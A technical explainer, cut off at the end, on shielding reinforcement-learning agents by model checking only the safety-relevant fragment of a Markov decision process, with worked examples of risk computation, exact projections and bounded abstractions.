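# Model checking only the safety-relevant part of a Markov decision process for reinforcement learning

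## Reinforcement learning, model checking and the problem of size

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Probabilistic model checking comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of a system from a mathematical model of it. A probabilistic model checker takes a model that includes chance and computes how likely an event is, such as a robot colliding with something after it turns left. An agent that tries actions at random has accidents, but a model checker can work out beforehand which actions are too dangerous to try. However, a model of a realistic task often has far more states than a computer can go through. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) proposed letting the agent learn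 the whole task but checking only the part of the model that affects safety.

### Markov decision processes and learning by trial

Reinforcement learning and model checking both start from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over next states. Reinforcement learning also uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. The states are the cells and the actions are the four compass directions. Because of a south-west wind, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability p and one cell north-east with probability 1 − p.

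A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it takes the sequence of states so far and returns a probability for each available action. The simplest policies use only the current state and pick a single action. Fixing the policy removes all choices from the MDP and leaves a chain of random events in which every outcome has a definite probability.

In reinforcement learning the agent does not know these probabilities at the start. It acts, sees the new state and the reward, adjusts its estimates and acts again, usually over many episodes. To find good actions it has to explore, which means trying some actions whose effects it does not yet know. Jansen and colleagues used a common method in their experiments, in which the agent takes the action that currently looks best 95% of the time and a random one the other 5%. Over 200 steps that comes to about ten random moves, and a single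 one next to a cliff can send the agent over the edge.

Even with a large penalty for accidents, an agent has to crash during training to learn from the penalty. After training, it can still prefer a risky shortcut, because the penalty is only one term in a sum and the time saved can outweigh it. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a second drone, which has to deliver a package past buildings in gusty wind. Trained with a penalty for crashes and no other safeguard, the agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, where the risk of hitting a building was relatively high.

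### What counts as safe

A safety specification states what must not happen. In the simplest case, it defines a set of bad states that the agent must never reach. For the drone, these are the cells that contain buildings, and for a warehouse robot, they are the states in which it occupies the same spot as another vehicle.

Some requirements concern a sequence of events rather than a single moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry, and whose inflow valve, once switched, must keep its setting for at least three seconds. A snapshot of the tank does not show whether the valve has closed too early. The rule can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually". A standard construction then turns the formula into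 a small automaton that keeps track of the relevant past events. For the tank, the automaton has six states plus an error state. If the automaton runs alongside the model, its error state becomes a bad state of the combined model.

"Do not reach a bad state" therefore covers these richer rules as well, but the model becomes several times larger. That rule does not cover goals such as "the drone eventually arrives", which is not a safety property because no flight of finite length can prove it false.

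### Computing the risk of an action

Take a state s and a number of steps h, the horizon. Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state from s within h steps. Three rules determine it:

- x(s, h) = 1 if s is a bad state
- x(s, 0) = 0 if s is not a bad state
- x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1) in all other cases

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the safest policy takes the action with the lowest risk. Value iteration applies the third rule to every state for h = 1, then for h = 2, and so on, with each round using the previous round's values.

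An example with four states is enough to show how this works: *start*, *bay*, *exit* and *crash*. A robot begins at *start*, and its goal is to reach *exit*; *crash* is the bad state. From *start*, it can cross a busy corridor, which leads to *crash* with probability 0.12 and *exit* with probability 0.88, or take a detour, which always leads to *bay*. There it can wait for a gap or push through. If it waits, it crashes with probability 0.1, reaches *exit* with probability 0.4, and stays in *bay* for another step with probability 0.5. If it pushes through, it crashes with probability 0.3 and reaches *exit* with probability 0.7. Once the robot reaches *exit*, it stays there.

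| Steps h | cross | detour | x(start, h) | wait | push | x(bay, h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| no limit | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In the first round the detour looks safe, because nothing can hit the robot within one step. In the second round the detour's risk at *start* rises to 0.10, the bay's value from round one. The risk of waiting is now 0.1 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.10 = 0.15. In the third round the detour's risk rises to 0.15 as well, so crossing, at 0.12, becomes the safer choice. A robot that looked only two steps ahead would still take the detour.

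The computed risk of waiting keeps rising, to 0.1875 and then towards 0.20, and a program has to stop before it reaches the limit, which introduces error. The model checkers PRISM and Storm use value iteration by default, and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the stopping problem affects practical benchmarks as well as contrived cases. It proposes a second run of value iteration, which computes the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. A robot that keeps waiting is still in the bay after three steps with probability 0.125, so its eventual risk must lie between the three-step risk of 0.175 and 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.30. When the horizon is fixed in advance, no approximation is needed, because h rounds give the exact h-step risk.

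A safety check needs the numbers in the action columns, which are action risks. The *action risk* of an action is the probability of reaching a bad state after taking it, provided that every later choice is the safest available. Jansen and colleagues call it the action-valuation. With no limit on steps, the detour has an action risk of 0.20, but a robot that takes the detour and then pushes through has a 0.30 probability of reaching a bad state. Action risk averages over everything outside the robot's control but assumes that the robot will always make the safest choice later, which is an odd assumption for an agent that is still learning.

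### Why the states multiply

For model checking over a fixed horizon, Könighofer and colleagues give a running time that is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. An older survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a higher general bound of |A| · |S|² operations per round, for |A| actions and |S| states. A round takes fewer operations if each action leads to only a few next states, as in most maps and games. For the wider range of properties that PRISM handles, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives a complexity that is polynomial in the size of the MDP.

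Model checking is polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the MDP itself can be very large. A state has to record everything that can vary, so each new variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. Suppose a warehouse map has 50 crossings and four vehicles. The learner chooses the actions of one vehicle, the *avatar*. The other three, called *adversaries*, move at random with certain probabilities and need not be hostile. The vehicles' positions give 50⁴ = 6.25 million combinations. Because the vehicles take turns, the state must also record whose turn it is, which brings the total to 25 million states. At eight bytes per state, one round of value iteration fills 200 megabytes, which a laptop can handle.

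Adding 20 packages, each either still on its shelf or already collected, multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or just over a million, to about 2.6 × 10¹³. A single round would fill about 210 terabytes. Each additional package doubles the number of states, and each additional vehicle multiplies it by more than 50. This growth is known as state explosion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best shielding methods of 2025 can handle environments with billions of states, so this warehouse is thousands of times too large for them. The PAC-MAN maze that Jansen and colleagues studied is even larger, with roughly 10⁵⁰ states.

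### Shields

A shield keeps a learning agent from carrying out actions that are too dangerous. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or let the agent choose and replace the action if it is unsafe. Bloem and others introduced the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, meaning programs that respond continuously to inputs, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning. Their shields are deterministic. They ignore probabilities, treat the environment as an opponent that may make any move the model allows, and block every action after which that opponent could force a violation. In the water-tank example, the shield blocks opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, up to two litres may flow in each second, and there may be no outflow.

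If the model is right, a deterministic shield prevents all violations, both during and after training. But it blocks any action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely. In the four-state example, every action leads to a state from which a crash is possible, so such a shield would block them all. Jansen and colleagues therefore built probabilistic shields, which block an action when its risk is too high relative to that of the safest action available in the same state. Könighofer and colleagues describe a variant with a fixed limit on the risk, and tested it on the drone in gusty wind with limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps. The agents allowed a little risk learned faster and collected more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed none, which flew the long way round the building. The test used only one small grid, which they designed themselves, but it shows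 that banning all risk can slow learning and reduce reward even where such a ban is feasible.

Allowing a small risk of harm, rather than none, also has a drawback. With a deterministic shield, checking each action separately is enough to make the whole run safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this is not true of the probabilistic shields in common use, because an agent can take several permitted risks in a row and exceed the total risk that the designer intended to allow. Both kinds of shield also depend on an accurate model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

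A shield requires only the risk of each action, since the agent learns for itself which route earns the most. The model can therefore be shrunk in ways that would ruin it for planning. One way is to drop variables that affect reward but not safety. In the warehouse, this removes the 20 packages and makes the model a million times smaller, provided that the other vehicles' movements do not depend on which packages are left. Another is to look only a few steps ahead, so that for each decision the model checker visits only the states within reach. The third is to split the problem by adversary and compute the risk of hitting each vehicle separately. Three models with two vehicles each have 3 × 50² = 7,500 combinations of positions in total, compared with 6.25 million in the joint model.

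## Separating what affects safety from what affects reward

Variables that affect only reward, such as the packages in the warehouse, are easiest to drop if the model represents them separately from the start. Jansen and colleagues therefore describe a task in two layers, a map on which the agents move and markers on the map that determine the rewards.

### The arena and its tokens

The starting point is an *arena*, a directed graph G = (V, E). The nodes in V are the places an agent can be, and the edges in E are the possible moves between them. One avatar and m adversaries stand on the nodes. In the warehouse, the nodes are crossings, the edges are corridors lined with shelves, and all the agents are forklifts. In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the player steers the avatar, PAC-MAN, through a maze, eating dots and trying to avoid the ghosts, which are the adversaries.

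The agents' positions on the graph are enough to define bad states such as collisions, but not rewards, which often depend on the past. For example, PAC-MAN gets ten points for a dot only the first time it passes, so an ordinary model would need two versions of the same edge, one with the dot and one without.

Jansen and colleagues represent rewards with tokens. A token function ∘ : E → {0, 1} assigns each edge 1 if its token is active and 0 otherwise. Taking an edge with an active token earns a reward, and in PAC-MAN doing so also deactivates the token for the rest of the game. Tokens can also represent costs. In a factory, an active token might mark a broken machine that costs money until a service robot has inspected it.

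### From the arena to the two models

The safety-relevant MDP has the state set V^(m+1) × {0, …, m}. Each state lists the positions of the avatar and the m adversaries, followed by a number for whose turn it is. The avatar has number 0, and the states in which it moves next are the *decision states*, since nobody has a choice in any other state. A round goes as follows:

1. In a decision state, the avatar has one action for each edge that leaves its node. If it takes the edge (v, v′), it arrives at v′ with certainty, and the turn passes to adversary 1.
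2. When it is adversary i's turn, there is only one action. The adversary moves along an edge drawn at random from its behaviour model, whose probabilities depend on where the adversary is and roughly where the avatar is.
3. The turn passes to adversary i + 1, or back to the avatar after adversary m. (The paper prints this update as "i + 1 modulo m", which would leave the last of several adversaries without a turn. It should be modulo m + 1.)

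All the randomness comes from the adversaries. Each action of the avatar leads to a single state, so the risk of an action is the lowest risk achievable from that state. Because the agents move one at a time, two vehicles that meet head-on cannot swap places without first standing on the same node, which counts as a collision in the model.

Each state of the full MDP also includes which edges have tokens, so the full MDP can have up to 2^|E| times as many states, where |E| is the number of edges. The factor is smaller in practice because some edges never carry a token and some combinations of tokens never occur.

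A map with 20 nodes, two adversaries and 30 edges that can carry tokens has 20³ = 8,000 combinations of positions and three possible turns, which gives 24,000 states without the tokens. A laptop can check those in well under a second. With the tokens, there are 24,000 × 2³⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ states.

For their PAC-MAN maze, Jansen and colleagues put the full MDP at roughly 10⁵⁰ states and the safety-relevant one at roughly 10¹². The ratio of 10³⁸ is about 2¹²⁶, which corresponds to about 126 dots, since each dot is either present or eaten. Positions alone would produce about the remaining 10¹² states. For example, a maze with 180 places and four ghosts has 180⁵ × 5 ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ states.

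They also report that the fragments in their experiments are at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models. The reduction is this large because their examples have many tokens. It takes 34 tokens to get a reduction of that size, and a task with only five tokens gets a factor of 32. Dropping tokens also doesn't reduce the number of agents, and 10¹² states are still too many to check at once.

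The same idea works for variables that are not tokens. For their delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues name the temperature and the goal's position as features that a shield can ignore. On their six-by-six grid, the goal's position alone could multiply the number of states by 36. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) credit the use of a safety-relevant fragment with making shielding scale at all.

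### When the smaller model gives the same risks

Deleting the tokens merges all the full states that agree on positions and turn into a single group. In the example with 30 tokens, each group contains 2³⁰ full states, and the fragment has one state for each group. The mapping from full states to groups is an *exact projection* if it leaves every action risk unchanged. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions for merging states that are enough to ensure this. They work with models whose probabilities are only known to lie within certain sets, but for an ordinary MDP their conditions come down to three:

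- **Bad states.** A group contains only bad states or none at all.
- **Actions.** All the states in a group offer the same actions.
- **Movement.** For each action and each group g′, the probability of moving into g′ is the same from every state in the current group.

Two merged states can satisfy the third condition even if they lead to different next states. Suppose that the avatar is about to drive along a corridor in two full states that differ only in whether a package on the far side of the warehouse is still on its shelf. The next states differ in the same way, but both belong to the group in which the avatar has reached the end of the corridor, and the avatar moves into that group with probability 1 from either state.

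Unusually, the list does not include rewards. Researchers have long merged equivalent states of MDPs, but normally to plan for reward in the smaller model. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) explains that stochastic bisimulation, the standard notion of equivalence, requires both the rewards and the movements to match. Under that rule, a state with a dot just ahead could not be merged with one in which PAC-MAN has already eaten that dot, since the same move earns ten points in the first and nothing in the second. Dropping the reward requirement allows 10³⁸ states to collapse into one.

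Induction on the number of steps proves that the three conditions are enough. As before, let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from the full state s within h steps. Let [s] be the group containing s, and let X(g, h) be the same lowest probability for group g, computed in the fragment. The claim is that x(s, h) = X([s], h) for every s and h.

When no steps are left (h = 0), each side is 1 if its state is bad and 0 otherwise. By the first condition, s is bad exactly when [s] is, so the two sides are equal.

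*One more step.* Suppose that the claim holds for h − 1 steps. Bad states have risk 1 in both models, so let s be a state that is not bad, and let a be one of its actions. The risk of a in the full MDP is

Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1).

By assumption, x(s′, h − 1) is the same number, X(g′, h − 1), for every s′ in a group g′. Collecting the terms group by group gives

Σ over g′ of [ Σ over s′ in g′ of P(s′ | s, a) ] · X(g′, h − 1).

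The inner sum is the probability of moving from s into g′. The third condition makes this probability the same for every state in [s], so it equals the fragment's probability P(g′ | [s], a). The expression is therefore the risk of a in the fragment. By the second condition, the same actions are available in s and [s], so the lowest risk is also the same in both, and x(s, h) = X([s], h).

The argument works for every h, and therefore also for the risk with no limit on steps, because the h-step risks approach it as h grows. The argument also implies that, if the conditions hold, looking at the tokens does not help the avatar stay safe, even though a policy in the full MDP can see them and a policy in the fragment cannot.

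The models of Jansen and colleagues meet all three conditions by construction. Bad states depend only on positions, the edges leaving a node depend only on the graph, and the behaviour models do not include tokens. Reducing the model from 10⁵⁰ to 10¹² states therefore loses nothing relevant to safety, provided that the larger model describes the game correctly. If tokens affect danger in the real task, both models are wrong in the same way, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

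### Rewards that do affect safety

An error in the fragment is cautious if it overstates an action's risk and dangerous if it understates that risk. Which kind occurs depends on how the reward variable affects safety.

Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that has to pick up or drop off passengers at several points, each marked by a token. The safety specification might limit the probability of a collision with another car to 0.5%. Other drivers do not know who has ordered the taxi, so the tokens do not affect the traffic and can be left out of the safety-relevant fragment without error. But if waiting passengers stepped into the road and made nearby cars swerve, a fragment that left them out would understate the risk near every pick-up point.

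In the PAC-MAN experiments, the game restarts once PAC-MAN has eaten all the dots. If the specification covers a single game, PAC-MAN is out of danger at that point. The fragment has no dots, so its game continues and the ghosts are still a danger. The movement condition fails in states with one dot left, because the same move ends the game there but not in the other states of the group.

The error can only make the computed risks too high, because PAC-MAN can follow any policy from the fragment in the real game until the game ends, and it will get caught at most as often. The error also occurs only near the end of the game. PAC-MAN eats at most one dot per move, so if more dots remain than there are moves within the horizon, it cannot finish in time and the computed risks are exact. With the ten-step horizon that Jansen and colleagues used, only states with ten dots or fewer can be affected.

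But overstating risks does not always make a shield more cautious. The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues allows an action only if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk available in that state. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions that are up to twice as risky as the safest one. Suppose that the last dot lies in a dead end with a ghost close behind. PAC-MAN can eat the dot, which ends the game at once, or run the other way and be caught with probability 0.3. In the fragment, entering the dead end has a risk of 0.7. Half of that is 0.35, which is more than 0.3, so the shield blocks the move that actually carries no risk and allows only the one with a risk of 0.3. A shield with a fixed limit on risk can also block the safe move, but as long as the fragment never understates risks, it never permits an action whose true risk exceeds the limit.

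Many versions of PAC-MAN have a few larger "power pellets" that make the ghosts harmless for a short time. Touching a ghost is then bad in some states of a group and harmless in others, so the first condition fails. A designer can cautiously treat every contact as bad, but this overstates the risk, and PAC-MAN will flee from ghosts it could safely chase.

The designer can also make a less visible but dangerous error. If the ghosts run away while they are harmless, estimating their behaviour from whole games mixes fleeing ghosts with hunting ones. The ghosts in the fragment then hunt less than the real ones do when no pellet is active, which is when they can do harm.

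The remedy is to keep only what affects safety in the fragment. With four pellets and an effect that lasts up to 20 steps, the fragment needs 2⁴ = 16 pellet settings and 21 timer values, which makes it 336 times larger. That increase is far smaller than a factor of 2¹²⁶, and the ordinary dots can still be left out.

A fork-lift with a heavy package takes longer to stop. Suppose that driving on towards a crossing ends in a collision with probability 0.02 when the fork-lift is empty and 0.10 when it is loaded, and that slowing down has a risk of 0.01 in both cases. If the designer measured braking only with empty vehicles, the fragment has a risk of 0.02 for driving on. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows it, since half of 0.02 is no more than the lowest risk, 0.01. The shield therefore also lets a loaded fork-lift drive on, which is dangerous. It should block this, since half of 0.10 is five times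 the lowest risk. If the designer instead assumes the heaviest load throughout, the shield errs on the side of caution and slows down empty vehicles unnecessarily.

If the fragment includes a bit for whether the avatar is loaded, it also needs the package tokens, because the avatar becomes loaded when it passes a shelf that still has a package on it. To keep the projection exact, the designer has to start with the variables that define bad states and available actions, add everything that influences how those variables change, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. The resulting set is called the cone of influence in model checking. For power pellets the procedure stops early, because the timer depends only on the pellets. For the load, it puts every package back into the fragment. Ending the game at the last dot causes the same problem, since whether the game is over depends on all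 the dots.

In such cases the designer can replace the exact answer with an estimate that does not understate the risk, for example by using an abstraction that gives an upper bound.

In the warehouse of Jansen and colleagues, the other fork-lifts also fetch packages and take them to the exit. It would be natural for them to drive to aisles where packages remain. But the behaviour models depend only on positions, so at best they average the fork-lifts' behaviour over full and empty shelves.

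Suppose a fork-lift at a junction turns into a narrow aisle with probability 0.9 if the aisle contains packages and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the aisle contained packages in half of the observations. The behaviour model then averages these probabilities to 0.5. If meeting the fork-lift in the aisle means a collision, the fragment overstates the risk of entering the aisle when it has no packages and understates it when there are some.

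These two errors do not cancel out. The avatar also earns its reward by collecting packages, so it will mostly want to enter the aisle when packages are there. If it enters only then, its risk is 0.9 each time, not 0.5. The reward therefore attracts the learner to the places where the error is dangerous. The problem may be smaller near the exit, because every fork-lift has to go there with whatever it has picked up, and Jansen and colleagues shielded only the two to eight crossings closest to the exit. A ghost that sped up as the dots ran out would cause a similar error. Its average speed would be too high for the start of the game, which would make the shield more cautious than necessary, and too low for the end, which would be dangerous.

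### Why the agent still learns in the full MDP

The fragment cannot be used to find the policy that earns the most reward while staying safe. Suppose PAC-MAN is at a fork and one dot remains. The best move depends on whether the dot is to the left or the right, but the fragment has a single state for these two full states. The fragment does contain a safest policy, but that policy may well keep PAC-MAN in a corner away from the ghosts for the whole game.

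Jansen and colleagues note that if the reward function is known, one could in principle build the full MDP and compute the best safe policy without learning, but that the 2^|E| token settings make this infeasible for all but very small examples. The agent therefore learns in the full task, where it can see the tokens and collect the rewards. Before each move, the shield ignores the tokens in the current state and looks up the risks of the available actions in a table computed from the fragment.

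In the example with 20 nodes and 30 tokens, the table covers 8,000 decision states and works for all 2³⁰ token settings. If the packages are on different shelves tomorrow, the table stays the same, as long as the packages do not affect safety. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey of methods that enforce safety while a system runs, describes another method with the same division. That method uses a model of the safety aspects alone to restrict exploration, and the agent learns the best policy for the whole problem within those restrictions.

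A learner can cope with 10⁵⁰ states, which a model checker cannot, because it does not have to visit them all. The PAC-MAN agent of Jansen and colleagues describes each situation by three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost is imminent, and whether a ghost is one step away. What it learns about one situation carries over to others with similar features. This is good enough for finding a decent route, but it gives no guarantee. If a model checker grouped states this loosely, the risks it computed would be unreliable.

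A shield that ignores the tokens might rule out the best safe policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues address this for their own shield, which gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run. They prove that if the merging meets their conditions, every policy the shield permits stays within the budget in the full model, which may have infinitely many states as long as the merged model is finite. They also prove that the shield permits a policy nearly as good as the best safe one, but this requires the further assumption that the sequence of merged states and actions so far determines the full state.

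PAC-MAN satisfies this assumption if the dots start in fixed places and only PAC-MAN eats them, because its past positions then determine which dots are left. A warehouse where new orders arrive at random violates the assumption. Suppose a valuable package appears behind a busy crossing with probability 0.5, driving across has a risk of 0.08, staying put has none, and the risk budget is 0.05. Crossing only when the package is there has an overall risk of 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, which is within the budget. But the shield does not track the package, so it calculates the risk as if the agent crossed every time, which gives 0.08, and lets the agent cross with a probability of at most 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625. The agent therefore has to leave the package behind at least three out of every eight times it appears, even though all the risks in the fragment are correct.

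## Abstractions that bound the risk when the separation is not exact

In the examples so far, a designer decided which variables affect safety. With a formal model of the whole task, an algorithm can make or check that decision. If no exact reduction is small enough, a model checker can still merge states that behave differently, as long as it computes a range for each risk instead of a single number.

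### Finding an exact fragment by algorithm

The method that takes the least computation is the dependency analysis that produces the cone of influence. Model checkers such as PRISM read a model as a short text that lists the variables and the rules for how each one changes. A program can find the dependencies by checking which variables each rule mentions, without building any states.

The warehouse with four vehicles and 20 packages has 25 variables: four positions, the turn, and one yes-or-no variable per package. Collisions depend on the positions, and the rules for moving a vehicle use only the positions and the turn. The analysis therefore keeps those five variables and drops the packages. Its running time depends on the length of the model's written description, not on the model's 2.6 × 10¹³ states.

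The cone of influence keeps every variable that matters, but it can also keep some that don't. For example, if the rule for a fork-lift's turns mentions shelf 7, the analysis keeps the variable for that shelf, even if the fork-lift turns left with probability 0.5 whether the shelf is full or empty. The analysis also has to keep or drop each variable as a whole. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of an electric taxi that must not run out of battery. The cone drops the variable for whether the passenger is on board, but it keeps all six battery levels, even where one level more or less makes no difference.

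Bisimulation minimisation compares the behaviour of states instead of the text of the rules. It looks for the coarsest grouping that meets the exactness conditions:

1. Put the bad states in one group and sort the others by which actions they offer.
2. Look for a group in which some action leads to another group with different probabilities from different members. Split it so that members with the same probabilities stay together.
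3. Repeat until no group needs splitting.

This procedure never separates the states with and without shelf 7's package, which shows that shelf 7 is irrelevant. Every split adds at least one group, so there are at most as many splits as states. A simple version reads all the transitions before each split, and more efficient versions avoid much of this work. Checking a designer's proposed grouping takes only one pass, since the grouping is exact if nothing needs splitting.

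However, even a single pass requires the full model. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains that nearly all minimisation algorithms need every state and transition to be available, so they fail on a very large model even if the minimised version would be tiny. For PAC-MAN, the algorithm would have to process 10⁵⁰ states to reduce them to the 10¹² that are needed. Storm can reduce the memory required by storing the model as a decision diagram, a graph in which repeated parts appear only once. This has made some otherwise intractable models tractable, but it depends on the model having a regular structure.

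Minimisation can also keep too many states separate, because it preserves a whole class of properties, not just the risk of reaching a bad state. For example, two states with crash probabilities of 0.100 and 0.101 stay separate, although hardly any shield would treat them differently.

### Merging states that differ

The fork-lift brakes more slowly with a load, and the load depends on all the packages, so an exact fragment is too large. Suppose driving on at a crossing leads to a crash with probability 0.1 if the fork-lift is empty and 0.3 if it is loaded. The designer leaves out the load, which merges the two states.

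One way to fill in the missing probability is to average the risks of the two states. Driving on has a risk of 0.3 when the fork-lift is loaded and 0.1 when it is empty, so equal weights give 0.2, which is wrong for both. The shield would let the loaded fork-lift drive on if the limit were 0.25, and would stop the empty one if the limit were 0.15. Better data would not settle the weights, because they depend on what the agent does. If it learns to collect more packages and arrives loaded nine times out of ten, the average rises to 0.28.

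An abstraction with bounds keeps both numbers and puts the risk of driving on between 0.1 and 0.3. A shield with a fixed risk limit can then use the upper bound. It may stop an empty fork-lift unnecessarily, but it won't let a loaded one exceed the limit.

There is more than one way to carry such bounds through a longer calculation. An interval MDP stores a lowest and a highest value for each transition probability, while a stochastic game also keeps track of which probabilities belong together. Suppose that driving on can also lead to the bay from the four-state example, where the risk is 0.20:

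| Load | crash | bay | exit | total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| loaded | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

The interval MDP allows any combination of probabilities within the ranges that adds up to 1. The worst combination is a crash with probability 0.3, the bay with 0.3 and the exit with 0.4, which gives a risk of 0.36, although neither load has these probabilities. The best combination gives 0.16. The game uses only the two real rows, so it bounds the risk between 0.20 and 0.32. This is consistent with the experiments of Schmidt and colleagues, who compared averages, intervals and games on standard benchmarks and got the best results from games.

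### Why the load needs a second player

The merged model has two kinds of choice. The avatar chooses an action, and something has to choose whether the fork-lift is loaded. The simplest solution would be to treat both as choices of the avatar, since an MDP already allows for choices. Take the original crossing again, now with two more actions:

| Action | risk if empty | risk if loaded |
|---|---|---|
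| drive on | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| wait | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| cut across | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The lowest achievable risk is 0.10 for an empty fork-lift and 0.20 for a loaded one. If the avatar makes both choices, model checking gives a lowest risk of 0.10 even for a loaded fork-lift, because the avatar can choose to treat it as empty. The only safe upper bound in this model is the highest risk over all choices, 0.90, which assumes that the avatar cuts across, so the resulting range is too wide to be of much use.

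Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker solved this problem in 2006 with *game-based abstraction*, which lets a second player choose the hidden state. The model checker solves the game twice. If the second player works against the avatar, it picks "loaded", the avatar waits, and the risk is 0.20. If the second player helps, the risk is 0.10. The range from 0.10 to 0.20 is the narrowest that contains both true values.

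In general, let U(g, h) be the upper bound and L(g, h) the lower bound on the lowest risk within h steps from any state in group g. Both are 1 for bad groups, and both are 0 for other groups when h = 0. Otherwise:

- U(g, h) = max over s in g of min over a of Σ P(g′ | s, a) · U(g′, h − 1)
- L(g, h) = min over s in g of min over a of Σ P(g′ | s, a) · L(g′, h − 1)

The sums run over the possible next groups g′. The true state is always one the second player can pick, so by induction its risk lies between L and U.

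The upper bound also depends on who chooses first. In the equations, the second player picks the state and then the avatar responds. In the games of *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011), the avatar commits to an action before the second player picks the state. The worst-case risk is then 0.30 for driving on, 0.25 for waiting and 0.90 for cutting across, so the upper bound rises from 0.20 to 0.25. This is the lowest bound a fork-lift can guarantee with a fixed action if it doesn't know its own load. A real fork-lift knows its load, so the tighter bound of 0.20 is valid for its later choices. But a table with one entry per group and action still has to list the worst case for each action.

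### What a shield can do with a range

A fixed limit needs only upper bounds on risk, but the δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues compares each action's risk with the lowest risk, so it needs lower bounds too. The exact shield is sure to allow an action only if δ times the action's upper bound is at most the *lower* bound on the lowest risk. At the crossing with δ = 0.5, that lower bound is 0.10. Halving the upper bounds gives 0.15 for driving on (half of 0.30) and 0.125 for waiting (half of 0.25), so a shield using these bounds could not allow either, let alone cutting across, and would block every action.

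If the designer treats the upper bounds as the risks, the lowest risk becomes 0.25 and the shield allows both driving on and waiting. But the exact shield would not let an empty fork-lift wait, because half of 0.25 is more than 0.10.

The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are a better fit because they work with any valid upper bound. Their method needs a risk value for each state, chosen so that another round of value iteration would not increase any of them. Such values never understate the worst-case risk in the merged model, so the guarantee about the risk budget still holds.

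They also calculate how much reward the agent can lose when the bound is imprecise. Let e be the largest amount by which the bound overstates the risk in any merged state, and let r be the permitted risk minus the bound at the start. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2B · e / (e + r), under the same assumption about past states and actions as before. With a permitted risk of 0.05, a bound of 0.03 at the start and e = 0.001, the loss is at most about 0.1 · B. With e = 0.01 the limit rises to about 0.67 · B, which is too loose to tell us much about how well the agent will do.

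### Splitting only where it matters

Whether the range for driving on is too wide depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.35, the shield can allow the action for both loads, and with a limit of 0.05, it can block the action for both. A limit of 0.25 falls inside the range from 0.1 to 0.3, so the decision depends on the load. The model checker then splits the group in two, and the shield lets the empty fork-lift drive on and stops the loaded one. This method, called *abstraction refinement*, starts with a few large groups, computes bounds, splits groups whose bounds are too wide to decide, and repeats.

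Refinement also avoids the all-or-nothing problem of the cone of influence. The fragment can track the load without the packages if a second player decides, whenever the avatar passes a shelf, whether there was a package on it. This doubles the fragment from 25 million to 50 million states, whereas including the packages would bring it to 2.6 × 10¹³. The bounds have to allow for a package on every shelf, even a shelf the avatar has just emptied. If they are too wide near a busy crossing, the designer can add the nearest shelf's package to the fragment, which doubles the number of states again.

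Storm runs a refinement loop of this kind automatically. It derives the game from the text of the model, so it never builds the full state space and can handle some infinite models. It must solve a series of logical satisfiability problems to do this, which is often the slowest part of the procedure. *MeGARA* (2014), a tool for models in which some steps take a random amount of time, decides where to split by comparing the strategies behind the lower and upper bounds. The bounds can differ only if the strategies do, so it looks for reachable states where the strategies differ.

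No splitting rule guarantees a small abstraction. If small differences between states matter everywhere, the refinement loop can continue until it has separated nearly all the states that bisimulation minimisation would separate, solving a game in every round.

### Visiting only part of the full model

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) use partial exploration in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*. This method keeps the full model without merging any states, but builds only the states needed for the bounds. Every new state starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. The algorithm simulates a path, adds the states it reaches, and updates the bounds along the path. It stops when the two bounds at the starting state are close enough.

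In the four-state example, crossing the corridor has a known risk of 0.12. The detour leads to the bay, whose bounds change as follows:

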